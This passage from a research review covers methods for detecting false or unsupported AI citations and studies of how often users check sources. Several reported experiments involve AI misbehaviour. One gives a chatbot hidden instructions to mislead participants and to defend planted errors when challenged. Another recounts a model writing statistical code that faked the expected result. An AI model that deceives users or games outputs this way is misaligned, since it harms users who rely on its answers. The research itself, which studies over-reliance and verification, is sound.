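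Claims may be harder to check against real web pages than against court decisions. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 claims with links, many of which they had deliberately made wrong. One claim called a Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The models' F1 scores for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of supported claims that a model approves with the share of its approvals that are right, so a model with 75% on both would score 0.75.

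Of the eight models tested as judges, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest and GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest, scored lowest. Opus cost about 49 times as much per decision, but the differences among all eight scores could be due to chance, so a more expensive judge may not be worth the money. Some of the correct answers were also uncertain. Six models had labelled the claims, and a human reviewer settled their disagreements. When the labelling models disagreed about whether a source supported a claim, none of them matched the reviewer more than 67% of the time.

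### BibAgent and sources behind a paywall

Li and colleagues designed BibAgent to use compute-intensive reasoning only for hard cases. It first picks the ten paragraphs of the cited paper that are closest in meaning to the citing sentence, and a second model narrows these to three. A small model then reads them three sentences at a time and estimates the probability that each group supports or contradicts the citing sentence. If either probability exceeds 0.9, BibAgent accepts that verdict. Otherwise it adds the sentences on either side of the citing sentence and tries again. If the case is still unclear, a large model answers five times, and BibAgent takes the majority answer or calls the citation undecidable if fewer than 60% of the answers agree.

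To test it, Li and colleagues built MisciteBench, a set of 6,350 faulty citations to 254 papers, one from each subject category in a standard index of journals. They chose papers whose contents several strong models could not recall, so that a model had to read the source. A model wrote the faulty citations, and another model and human experts checked them. There are equal numbers of five kinds of error:

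- The reference is untraceable or credits the wrong authors.
- The source is unsuitable as evidence, for example because the journal has retracted it.
- The text distorts what the source says.
- The text applies a finding to people or conditions that the source did not study.
- The text overstates the strength of the evidence, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause.

Every model that Li and colleagues tried scored higher with BibAgent than when given the whole paper in a single prompt. GPT-5's score rose from 92.1% to 98.8%, and the small Qwen3 VL 8B's from 54.8% to 80.2%. BibAgent also processed 45% to 79% fewer tokens.

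These scores are generous, because each system had three attempts and passed if any one of them gave the right verdict and the right explanation. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the three attempts to believe. The scores also don't show how often BibAgent would reject a correct citation, because every citation in the set is faulty.

For a paper that BibAgent cannot open, it consults other papers that cite it. It collects what each of them says about the closed paper, groups the statements by subject and writes one summary for each group. Each summary j gets a vote, vⱼ, of +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The vote has a weight, γⱼ, based on how influential the citing papers are, and the weights add up to 1. The result is:

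V = v₁γ₁ + v₂γ₂ + … + vₖγₖ

Suppose a summary with a weight of 0.6 contradicts the claim, one with a weight of 0.3 is neutral and one with a weight of 0.1 supports it. Then V is −0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.5. BibAgent labels a citation faulty if V is below −0.3, as it is here, and supported if V is above 0.3.

On the 3,810 simpler errors in MisciteBench, this method scored 80.3% with GPT-5, compared with 36.2% when GPT-5 searched the web for the closed paper's contents. However, BibAgent abstains if it finds fewer than six citing papers, so it can't help with the rarely cited and very recent papers that models most often get wrong. The citing papers may also share a misreading, which BibAgent would count as agreement. Samsonau mentions an analysis of copied misprints which estimated that authors take 70% to 90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the original. Li and colleagues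 acknowledge the risk of shared misreadings, and also warn that weighting by influence may favour established communities.

### Semantic entropy

Some checks need no source. Like Naser's agreement filters, they rely on a model giving the same answer each time it is asked about a fact it has learned, and different answers when it hasn't learned the fact. But the wording may vary even when the answer stays the same, as with "Kingma and Ba" and "Diederik Kingma with Jimmy Ba", which name the same people.

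Farquhar and colleagues (2024) introduced semantic entropy in *Nature* to measure disagreement in meaning. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from their Oxford research group, presents the method as progress on part of the hallucination problem. A program asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then calculates:

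H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the result is in units called nats. Suppose a user asks ten times who wrote a certain paper. Four answers name one team, three name another, two name a third and one names a fourth:

| Group | Share of answers (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| First team | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| Second team | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Third team | 0.2 | 0.322 |
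| Fourth team | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.28 |

The semantic entropy is 1.28 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, and 2.30 (ln 10) if all ten differed. A user or developer has to choose how high the entropy must be before an answer is treated as suspect. The question also has to have a single answer. A request for "a good paper on quantization" could produce ten different papers, and so a high entropy, even if all of them are real.

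Semantic entropy measures consistency, so it can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time. For example, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly credited Kaplan with "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". If it did so in ten out of ten answers, the entropy would be 0. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Long sessions probably make this weakness worse. Once a false reference is in the context, the model can copy it into every new answer, and the answers will agree for that reason alone. Someone who wants to test a reference from a long session should therefore ask about it in a new session. This advice follows from how the method works, but none of these studies tested it.

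### Questioning a model about its references

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) adapted repeated questioning to references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They asked the model directly whether a given reference existed, and indirectly by asking who wrote it, without suggesting any names. They repeated the indirect question several times, each time without the earlier answers, and measured how much the author lists overlapped. If a model invented the title, it has no stored list of authors to recall, so the names are likely to change between answers.

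A model can answer "yes" to the direct question without knowing anything about the paper, so the indirect question is harder to pass by accident. But the indirect question can wrongly flag real papers, because a model's answers about the co-authors of an obscure paper might well disagree. Given Niimi's results for GPT-4.1, agreement on the first author may be a fairer test.

More recent results suggest that a model's direct judgment of its own work can be nearly useless. Dassen and colleagues tried to detect citations that did not support the sentence they were attached to by asking two small Llama models whether what they had written was correct and measuring the probability they gave to the answer "true". With the 8-billion-parameter model, the method caught 91.5% of the bad citations, but only 15.5% of the citations it flagged were bad. About 19% of all the citations were bad, so flags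 placed at random would have been right slightly more often. Larger models may judge their own work better, and this study tested whether citations supported the text, while Agrawal and colleagues asked whether the cited works existed.

### Probes that read hidden activations

While a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, known as its hidden activations. A probe is a small separate program that looks for a pattern in these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

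p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

The h values are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training the probe. The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

To train a probe to detect invented names, researchers first have a model write long answers. They use web search to label the people, dates and citations in those answers as real or invented, then adjust the probe's weights until its output matches the labels. The probe can then score each token as the model produces it. With almost no extra computation, a program could highlight a suspicious surname before the model has finished the reference. The approach works on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

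The signal is plausible, because Nguyen and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which probes of hidden activations could detect whether a question was answerable. But a probe may only learn which kinds of question tend to produce errors, as Kazei's results for Qwen suggest. A probe trained on names is also of little use for detecting unsupported claims, because every name in them may be real.

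Dassen and colleagues' detector, FACTUM, is aimed at those claims. It examines the moment when a model that is writing from supplied documents produces the number of the source it is citing. Attention heads bring in information from the documents, and the MLP blocks add what the model learned in training. FACTUM calculates four scores:

- **Contextual alignment** measures how closely the model's state matches the parts of the documents it is attending to.
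- **Attention sink usage** is the share of attention that goes to the very first token, which models seem to use when they combine information.
- **Parametric force** is the size of the change that the MLP makes.
- **Pathway alignment** compares the direction of that change with the direction of the change from attention. It is +1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

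Dassen and colleagues tested FACTUM on reports that two small Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents each, using the 2024 NeuCLIR dataset. A larger Llama model judged whether each citation was correct. The 8-billion-parameter model's citations included 465 judged correct and 107 judged bad. Given one of each, FACTUM would rate the bad citation as more suspicious 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It caught 68.8% of the bad citations, but only 33.4% of the citations it flagged were bad, so a user would have to look up about three flagged citations to find one error.

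Parametric force was higher for correct citations than for incorrect ones, which counts against the theory that models cite wrongly mainly because they rely too much on knowledge from training. Dassen and colleagues suggest that in a correct citation, this knowledge corroborates the text the model was given.

A replication by Semmar and Sanjuan (2026), *Réévaluation de FACTUM*, casts doubt on the detector. They say its trends are largely reproducible on Llama models, but their figures are much weaker. In the same kind of comparison, FACTUM picked out the bad citation 52.9% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 57.1% for the smaller Llama. It did no better than chance for two Ministral models, which come from a different developer. Semmar and Sanjuan had to reconstruct some of the internal measurements for the Ministral models, which may explain part of that failure but not the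 low Llama results.

### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support check | The full text of the source | Reading time or many model calls | Plausible details that the source never mentions |
| SAFE | Web search | Five searches per claim | True claims with the wrong source, and errors that short extracts hide |
| BibAgent without the source | At least six open papers that cite it | Reading all of those papers | Misreadings that the citing papers share |
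| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers from the model | Several extra answers per question, often ten | Falsehoods that the model repeats consistently |
| Questions about a reference | Repeated answers from the model | A few short answers per reference | False references that the model describes consistently, and unsupported claims |
| Activation probe | Access to the model's internal activity, and labelled examples | Training, then very little | Unsupported claims with real names |
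| FACTUM | Access to the model's internal activity, and the source documents | Training and extra calculations for each citation | Nearly a third of bad citations in its best test |

Users of commercial chatbots usually can't inspect a model's hidden activations, so only the developers could offer them probes. But users can repeat a question in a new session, which is a quick way to decide which references to look up first. Even if the model names the same authors every time, their paper may not support the claim.

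When a model writes from retrieved pages, a detector can combine checking claims against those pages with measuring the model's uncertainty. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces a detector called FRANQ, which uses one measure of uncertainty for statements that follow from the pages and another for statements that don't. The distinction matters because a model can copy a false statement from the pages or add a true one that they don't contain.

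## How often people check sources and which errors they miss

Methods for detecting false citations only help if people use them, and for most people that means opening a link or looking up a title. Researchers have studied whether people do this by surveying them, recording their clicks, and planting errors in a model's answers to see how many end up in the user's work. The results differ widely. Most academics in one survey said they always verify references from AI tools, while Google users almost never open the sources cited in AI summaries. This evidence comes from surveys, browsing logs and short tasks, so it provides little information about long sessions.

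### What people say they do

After their audit, Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about their citation habits. They posted a link on social media and emailed 300 researchers picked at random from the author lists and programme committees of leading conferences. They received 97 responses and excluded three whose respondents said both that they often paste references unchecked and that they verify every field.

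| Question | Who answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do you verify a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool? | 75 AI users | 87% always |
| Have you cited a paper that AI suggested without reading it in full? | 75 AI users | 17% yes |
| Have you ever pasted a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it? | 94 researchers | 41.5% yes, including 14% often |
| Do you verify that a cited paper contains the claim? | 84 authors | 57% every time |
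| Do you cite a paper from its abstract or title if you can't find the full text? | 84 authors | 45% at least when necessary |
| Do you check the references when you review a paper? | 30 reviewers | 23% carefully, 60% by skimming, 17% no |

In Xu and colleagues' survey, 87% of respondents said they always verify AI references, and 41.5% admitted to pasting entries unchecked. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated their diligence. They may be right, but both answers could be true, because the second question covered any entry from the internet at any time. Two-thirds of those who had pasted an unchecked entry said they rarely did so. A researcher could reasonably distrust a chatbot and trust Google Scholar, whose "Cite" button was the main source of bibliographic details for 73% of authors. That trust can also be misplaced. The false reference that Xu and colleagues found in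 16 papers, a wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix, may have come from the citation button on OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review.

A stronger reason to doubt the 87% is that 25 of the 75 AI users said they don't use language models to find references. At least 15 of the 65 people who claimed always to verify must be among those 25, so they were probably describing what they would do. Xu and colleagues also write that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations more often, but none of the survey's 40 questions measured this.

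The reviewers' answers are easier to believe because they are less flattering. Of the 30 reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly. When asked what they look for in a reference list, 28 chose missing related work and only about ten chose whether the papers exist. Two said they frequently click a DOI to confirm that a paper exists, while 15 rarely or never do. Twenty-four had never suspected a submission of containing fake references. Even if the sample were random, it is so small that the share who don't check thoroughly could easily be 60% or almost 90% in the wider population.

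People who use chatbots for everyday purposes say they check less consistently. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% selectively and 11% never.

A quarter of participants said their checking depended on the consequences of an error. One said they were more likely to check if a mistake would matter, if they knew little about the subject, or if the answer seemed illogical. Others checked only answers that seemed strange. For references, it makes sense to check when a mistake would matter or the subject is unfamiliar, but checking only what seems strange works poorly because a false reference usually looks like any other.

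Some participants also said that they verified everything, but then described relying on a chatbot's summaries without checking them. One, after seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey, worried about the texts they had already had summarised. Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their own university, LinkedIn and email. They argue that the number and variety of participants make the results representative of people from similar cultures, but a large sample doesn't correct for how people were recruited. Other surveys they mention suggest less checking. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

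### What people click

Surveys suggest that people open the sources behind AI answers far more often than browsing logs do. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people who had seen an AI answer in their search results said they always or often click its links, and another 37% said they sometimes do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsers of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025. These users clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with one of Google's AI summaries.

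If a third of users clicked on half of the AI answers they saw and everyone else never clicked, the overall rate would still be about 17%. The survey and the logs covered different people, so their results needn't match exactly, but a gap this large suggests that many people overestimate how often they click.

The logs probably miss some clicks. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier account of the same data, the researchers ran each search again in April to find out which links it produced. Google may have changed some summaries by then. The researchers also checked only the first three cited links and the page the user visited next. But they would have to have missed more than nine in ten clicks for the true rate to be 17%.

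Users also clicked ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15%) and ended their browsing session more often (26%, compared with 16%). These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. The researchers can't tell whether the summaries caused the differences, because Google tends to provide summaries for questions, which a sentence or two may be enough to answer. Their definition of ending a session is also broad, since it includes leaving the browser for five seconds.

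Click rates for chatbots depend heavily on who is counted. The Decoder reports from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* that 4% of all respondents in 27 markets say they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Everything-PR's summary of the same report puts the chatbot figure at 42%, but counts only people who use chatbots for news. The two figures are compatible because only about 10% of people use chatbots for news every week, and 42% of 10% is roughly 4%. Fewer than half of the people who click through from chatbots said they do so to verify facts.

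### Hovering and clicking in nine chat systems

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) observed how people use references when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. They had 12 undergraduates ask nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall and whether renewable energy or carbon capture is more effective against climate change. The students had to study each answer and assess its accuracy, but the instructions did not mention references.

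Software recorded when students clicked a reference or hovered over it, which opens a preview on most of the systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Students' average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most systems. It was also high for Qwen, although Ouyang and Narechania had given its references the lowest accuracy score of the nine systems.

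The paper does not make clear what these rates are percentages of, so it is hard to judge how low they are. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If students clicked 12% of the references, they opened about one source per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If 12% is instead the share of answers in which they clicked any reference, they accepted the other 88% without opening a source.

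Ouyang and Narechania suggest that high satisfaction with little checking may reflect a "trust gap", in which people accept plausible answers without verifying them. The results fit that interpretation but don't establish it. A student who already knew why leaves change colour, for example, may not have needed to check, and the researchers do not report whether the students' judgments of accuracy were right. The systems also date from July 2025, and 12 students are too few to compare nine systems reliably.

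### What clicks leave out

A user who opens a cited page may only glance at the title, see that it is on the right subject and go back to the chat. This is a rough check that the source exists, but not that it supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues found that research agents often cite relevant pages that don't support the claim. A click log would not distinguish this user from one who read the whole source.

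People can also check a claim without clicking the reference. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants searched Google separately, which would not show up in a count of clicks on cited links. Other people may ask a colleague or check a book.

Not checking at all can be sensible too. Suppose p is the chance that a reference is false, d is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the cost of an error that goes unnoticed and c is the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if:

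p × d × L > c

Suppose 7% of references are faulty, roughly the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. If looking up a title takes two minutes and catches 90% of faulty references, the check is worthwhile when a mistake would do more harm than losing about 32 minutes. That clearly includes a lawyer's court filing, but someone settling an argument with a friend can skip the check.

Users rarely know how likely an answer is to be wrong. They tend to judge this by how plausible the answer seems, and models are good at producing plausible references. A low click rate on sources therefore doesn't show whether people are careless or are choosing well what to check. To find out whether people accept errors, researchers have to know which answers are wrong.

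### Errors planted in a chatbot's answers

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 77 people from two universities who used a GPT-4 chatbot with hidden instructions to mislead them. Participants had to use it for three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. If they questioned a planted error, the chatbot defended it.

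| Task | Planted errors | What participants could check against |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with false reasons for it | Common sense |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered details | The article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 errors, such as false admission prices and attractions in other places | Web search |

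Each participant did the ranking task twice, once with the chatbot and once without it. Liu and colleagues scored each ranking by its average distance from an expert ranking:

S = (|e₁ − r₁| + |e₂ − r₂| + … + |e₁₂ − r₁₂|) / 12

Here e is an item's position in the expert ranking and r is its position in the participant's. The score leaves out three items from each scenario to make the two scenarios equally difficult. In the moon scenario, experts ranked water second and matches last, but the chatbot ranked water thirteenth and matches third. A participant who copied the chatbot's list would be off by an average of 6.25 places per item.

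Participants did significantly worse with the chatbot than without it in both scenarios. This is stronger evidence of harm than people agreeing with a wrong answer, because they might have made the same mistake alone. It also means people gave up judgments that were better than the chatbot's.

For the summaries and travel plans, Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the finished text. They report the distribution of these scores but not a simple detection rate. The scores can't fully replace a detection rate because participants can leave out an error without noticing it. For example, someone who notices none of the 11 altered details but happens to leave eight of them out of a short summary scores 3/11, the same as someone who spots eight and corrects them.

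Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether over-reliance shows in people's behavior while they work. They recorded scrolling, typing, clicking, copying and pasting, and cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds. Software grouped similar stretches, and the researchers found five patterns that came from participants with unusually high or low over-reliance.

| Behaviour | Careful users | Over-reliant users |
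|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing |
| Reading the task first (summary and trip) | Scrolled through the task page at the start | Did not show this pattern |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Read its answer, then ranked several items on their own | Went back to its answer for each item |
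| Editing (summary) | Made small changes at precise points | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Did not show this pattern | Paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer |

The hesitation pattern matters most for checking. These participants suspected a problem, and one objected, "But there is no air on the moon?" They took their doubts to the chatbot, though, which had instructions to defend its ranking, and one participant reported that it "convinced me". A real model might admit its mistake, so the experiment may exaggerate how often chatbots talk users out of their doubts. It still shows why asking a model to justify a reference is a poor substitute for looking the reference up. However, only nine people showed this pattern.

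Some of the other patterns result partly from how the score is calculated. Someone who pastes a whole paragraph into a travel plan also pastes every error in it, so people who copied more would have more surviving errors even if all participants were equally trusting. Time pressure could also have led people to copy more. The patterns are therefore useful warning signs, but researchers can't tell from them why a person accepted an error.

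None of the planted errors was a citation. The summary task came closest to checking whether a source supports a claim, because participants could compare each detail with the source in front of them. One alteration replaced "particulates" with "cells" in a statement about what sneezing flushes out. The altered version sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't go back to the article. A user checking a real citation usually has to find and open the source first, so errors of this kind would probably be harder to catch outside the experiment.

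### Doubting, checking and relying

Users may accept a false answer because they never doubted it, or because they doubted it but failed to find the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish these two cases in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of earlier studies. They focus on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer service assistant or a hospital's medical adviser. People use these chatbots to get something done and may assume that the organisation has checked the answers. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, misled a customer although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

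Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). They also separate attempted from successful verification. For example, a traveller who gets a wrong answer about refunds from an airline's chatbot might doubt it and look for the official policy, but read the policy for a different type of ticket and conclude that the chatbot was right. A log would show that the traveller checked the answer, and a survey would record them as careful, even though they missed the error.

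Most experiments can't show where this process breaks down. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two skepticism. Very few involved an actual organisation's chatbot, so the review mostly draws on related tasks such as web searches and quizzes. It does not show that people check an organisation's chatbot less than they would check ChatGPT.

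The distinction matters because different failures need different remedies. A general warning that AI can make mistakes might make users doubtful, but it doesn't identify which sentence to check or where to check it. In one trial in the review, such a warning made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited. Blanchard and colleagues think this is because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

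Ryser and colleagues describe earlier research in which people trusted answers more if they came with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones. Trust typically fell when people checked the references and found them wrong. Listing sources may therefore protect users who open them but reassure users who don't, and the click data suggest that far more users don't.

Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared different kinds of content within one experiment, so it is still unclear which kinds of error people miss most often. For example, we don't know whether people are better at spotting a false reference than a false price. Users might check citations and numbers more closely if they know that models often get them wrong.

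Users probably miss unsupported claims more than any other citation error, because these take the most reading to find and because answers written with web search still contain more of them than faulty references. Researchers could test this by planting equal numbers of each kind of citation error in one model's answers and counting how many of each users find.

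## Why checking weakens in long sessions and what restores it

There is little direct evidence that people check less as a session goes on, and none of it concerns citations. In the closest study, *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched 13 staff of an American research lab repair plans for dividing a task among several AI agents. The tasks included finding the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces and the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. Participants received a plan that could contain errors, corrected it with a language model's help, ran it and submitted an answer. They did this eight times, four with each of two versions of the software, and a visit lasted 70 to 171 minutes.

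Early on, participants often recalculated numbers by hand and read the agents' intermediate results. In the second half, they hurried to finish, checked less, and sometimes accepted results because they looked plausible. He et al. call this a "trust-fatigue paradox" because trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 on a 7-point scale while checking declined.

The two trust scores measure different things, however. Before the tasks, participants rated whether they trusted language models to give accurate information. Afterwards, they rated whether they trusted two editing features, which merge or split the steps of a plan, to make appropriate changes. A participant who doubted a chatbot's facts but trusted it to split a step in two could give both scores without changing their mind.

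The decline in checking is also an observation, not an experimental result. He and colleagues did not count the checks or vary the length of the session. Every task in the second half had a close counterpart in the first, so someone who had averaged the chapters of *Game of Thrones* may have needed to check less on the Harry Potter task. They also do not report whether answers became less accurate in the second half, which would help distinguish carelessness from practice.

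### What happens after a visible failure

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what makes people start and stop checking. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks, in two rounds of three, and an AI agent to write the code. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed an automatic test, and one that passed the test despite a hidden defect. For example, a program for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

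Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after the visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they received one correct program in between. This suggests that a failure makes people look closely and a single success is enough to stop them. In interviews before the experiment, one person gave an example of a failure prompting closer attention. An AI had cited an article that did not exist, and the discovery "snapped me out of it".

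The drop from 50% to 9% is probably exaggerated, though. The 11 cases came from only six people. Some defects were also much harder to find than others (success rates ranged from 8% to 75%), although the drop remained after adjusting for this. More importantly, participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before a visible failure. If the effect of the failure had simply worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9%. Overall, participants fixed 40% of the defects that followed a visible failure, no better than before one.

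Participants rarely realised they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program 4 or 5 out of 5.

### What regular users say

Interviews with regular users suggest that experience can make people check more. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, all but one of whom used language models. Thirty-one of the students described checking answers outside the model, and 12 described comparing answers from several models. Twenty-five described losing trust in the models, the opposite of what He and colleagues report.

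These are self-reports, and people tend to overstate how much they check. A student who describes a checking routine may also follow it for the first ten answers of an afternoon and skip it for the next thirty. But both accounts could be true, because they cover different lengths of time. Over months, a user meets enough failures to become wary, but may not notice any in a single afternoon.

One doctoral student in the interviews had relied heavily on ChatGPT for statistical code and became wary only when a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The model had written a function that generated the result the student expected, and the student had accepted it without noticing. After this and another failure, the student went back to consulting documentation first and used the model as a last resort.

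### Trust built by earlier correct answers

If people check less as a session goes on, there could be at least four causes: earlier correct answers build trust, people get tired, checking takes too long, or people lack the knowledge to judge what they find.

The idea that people become less attentive when a system works well is much older than chatbots. Dissanayake and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, which is called automation complacency.

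This seems to transfer to language models, at least in part. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also shows that people respond to a tool's record. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

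The bids fell less than the tool's record would justify. To a participant who expects to succeed with probability q and cares only about the average payoff, the chance is worth 0.50 × q dollars. The average bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, while the tool had succeeded in 90%, 70% and 50% of the demonstrations. Participants may have bid low because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted their skill, and some may have disliked the risk. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not how carefully people checked its output.

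A few correct answers are weak evidence that a model is reliable. If 7% of its references are faulty and the errors are independent, the chance that the first ten are all correct is 0.93¹⁰, or 48%. About half of the users who carefully checked ten references would find no errors, and might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that they could stop checking.

Complacency may last longer with citations than with the machines Bainbridge wrote about. When an automated plant fails, an alarm or a broken product usually reveals it. Nothing similar reveals a false reference, so users who have stopped checking don't see the errors that would prompt them to start again.

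### Fatigue

The standard evidence that attention fades comes from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour.

This transfers less well to chatbot sessions, because Mackworth's participants had nothing to do but wait, while chatbot users read, write and decide what to ask next. Users usually miss a false reference because they never open the source, not because they are too tired to notice evidence in front of them. Fatigue could still make them less willing to open it.

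He and colleagues attribute the decline they saw to fatigue, but their participants were also rushing to finish, and the two are hard to separate. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, performance improved as the session went on:

| Stage reached with a hidden defect | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
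| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Between rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had performed. They checked about as often afterwards, but found more defects. One participant who had failed a task without realising it suspected "a trap" and was more thorough in the second round. The feedback could have masked some fatigue, and practice may also have helped. The result shows that checking need not weaken over six demanding tasks, but chatbot users are rarely told which answers were wrong.

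Fatigue is a plausible contributor to weaker checking, but it has little direct support. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of giving some people a break halfway through and comparing their later checking with that of people who carried on. Stress may have a similar effect. One of Viana and colleagues' participants normally refused to use a model for brainstorming but did so when stressed and short of time.

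### The cost of checking

Suppose a model makes 40 cited claims during a session, and each takes five minutes to check. That is roughly the pace of the two students who checked replies for Fan and colleagues. Checking every claim would take:

40 × 5 = 200 minutes

Checking all 40 claims would take three hours and 20 minutes, which may be longer than the session. A user who sets aside an hour can check only 12 of them.

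It then matters which 12 they choose. Suppose 5% of the first 20 claims are wrong and 15% of the last 20, since error rates can rise over a conversation. The session then contains four errors on average. Checking 12 claims from the first half would find 0.6 errors on average, checking six from each half would find 1.2, and checking 12 from the second half would find 1.8. Someone who checks carefully at first and then stops is therefore checking the half with fewer errors.

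Several studies of programmers describe the burden of checking. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased the workload of developers who were trying to understand code, regardless of their experience or the code's length. They had to follow the code and also compare the AI's output with their own understanding. A practitioner quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reported working harder with AI because "I need to look through the result line by line". One of Viana and colleagues' participants gave up on language models for literature searches because sorting out the fake papers would have taken at least as long as finding real ones.

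But the effort of checking does not always stop people. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) describes programmers who finished the earlier stages of a task faster with AI and so had more time left for checking. Of the 16 who left the coding to the AI, 11 then examined the code by hand. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*. The average response to the statement that fact-checking AI takes too much time was 2.9 on a 5-point scale, close to neutral.

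If every claim takes the same time to check, that also explains why people check too little, but not why they would check less later in a session. The growing backlog of unchecked claims might explain the decline. A user who has left 25 claims unchecked needs more than two hours to catch up, and checking one more barely reduces that time. This is a guess, as none of these studies measured how a backlog affects people.

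### Lack of knowledge to judge

People may also miss errors even when they check. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In 65 of the 71 failures, participants had done more than run the required test. In 23 cases, however, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they produced output that revealed the defect but did not recognise what it meant. A reader who opens a cited paper can likewise find the right number without noticing that it contradicts the claim.

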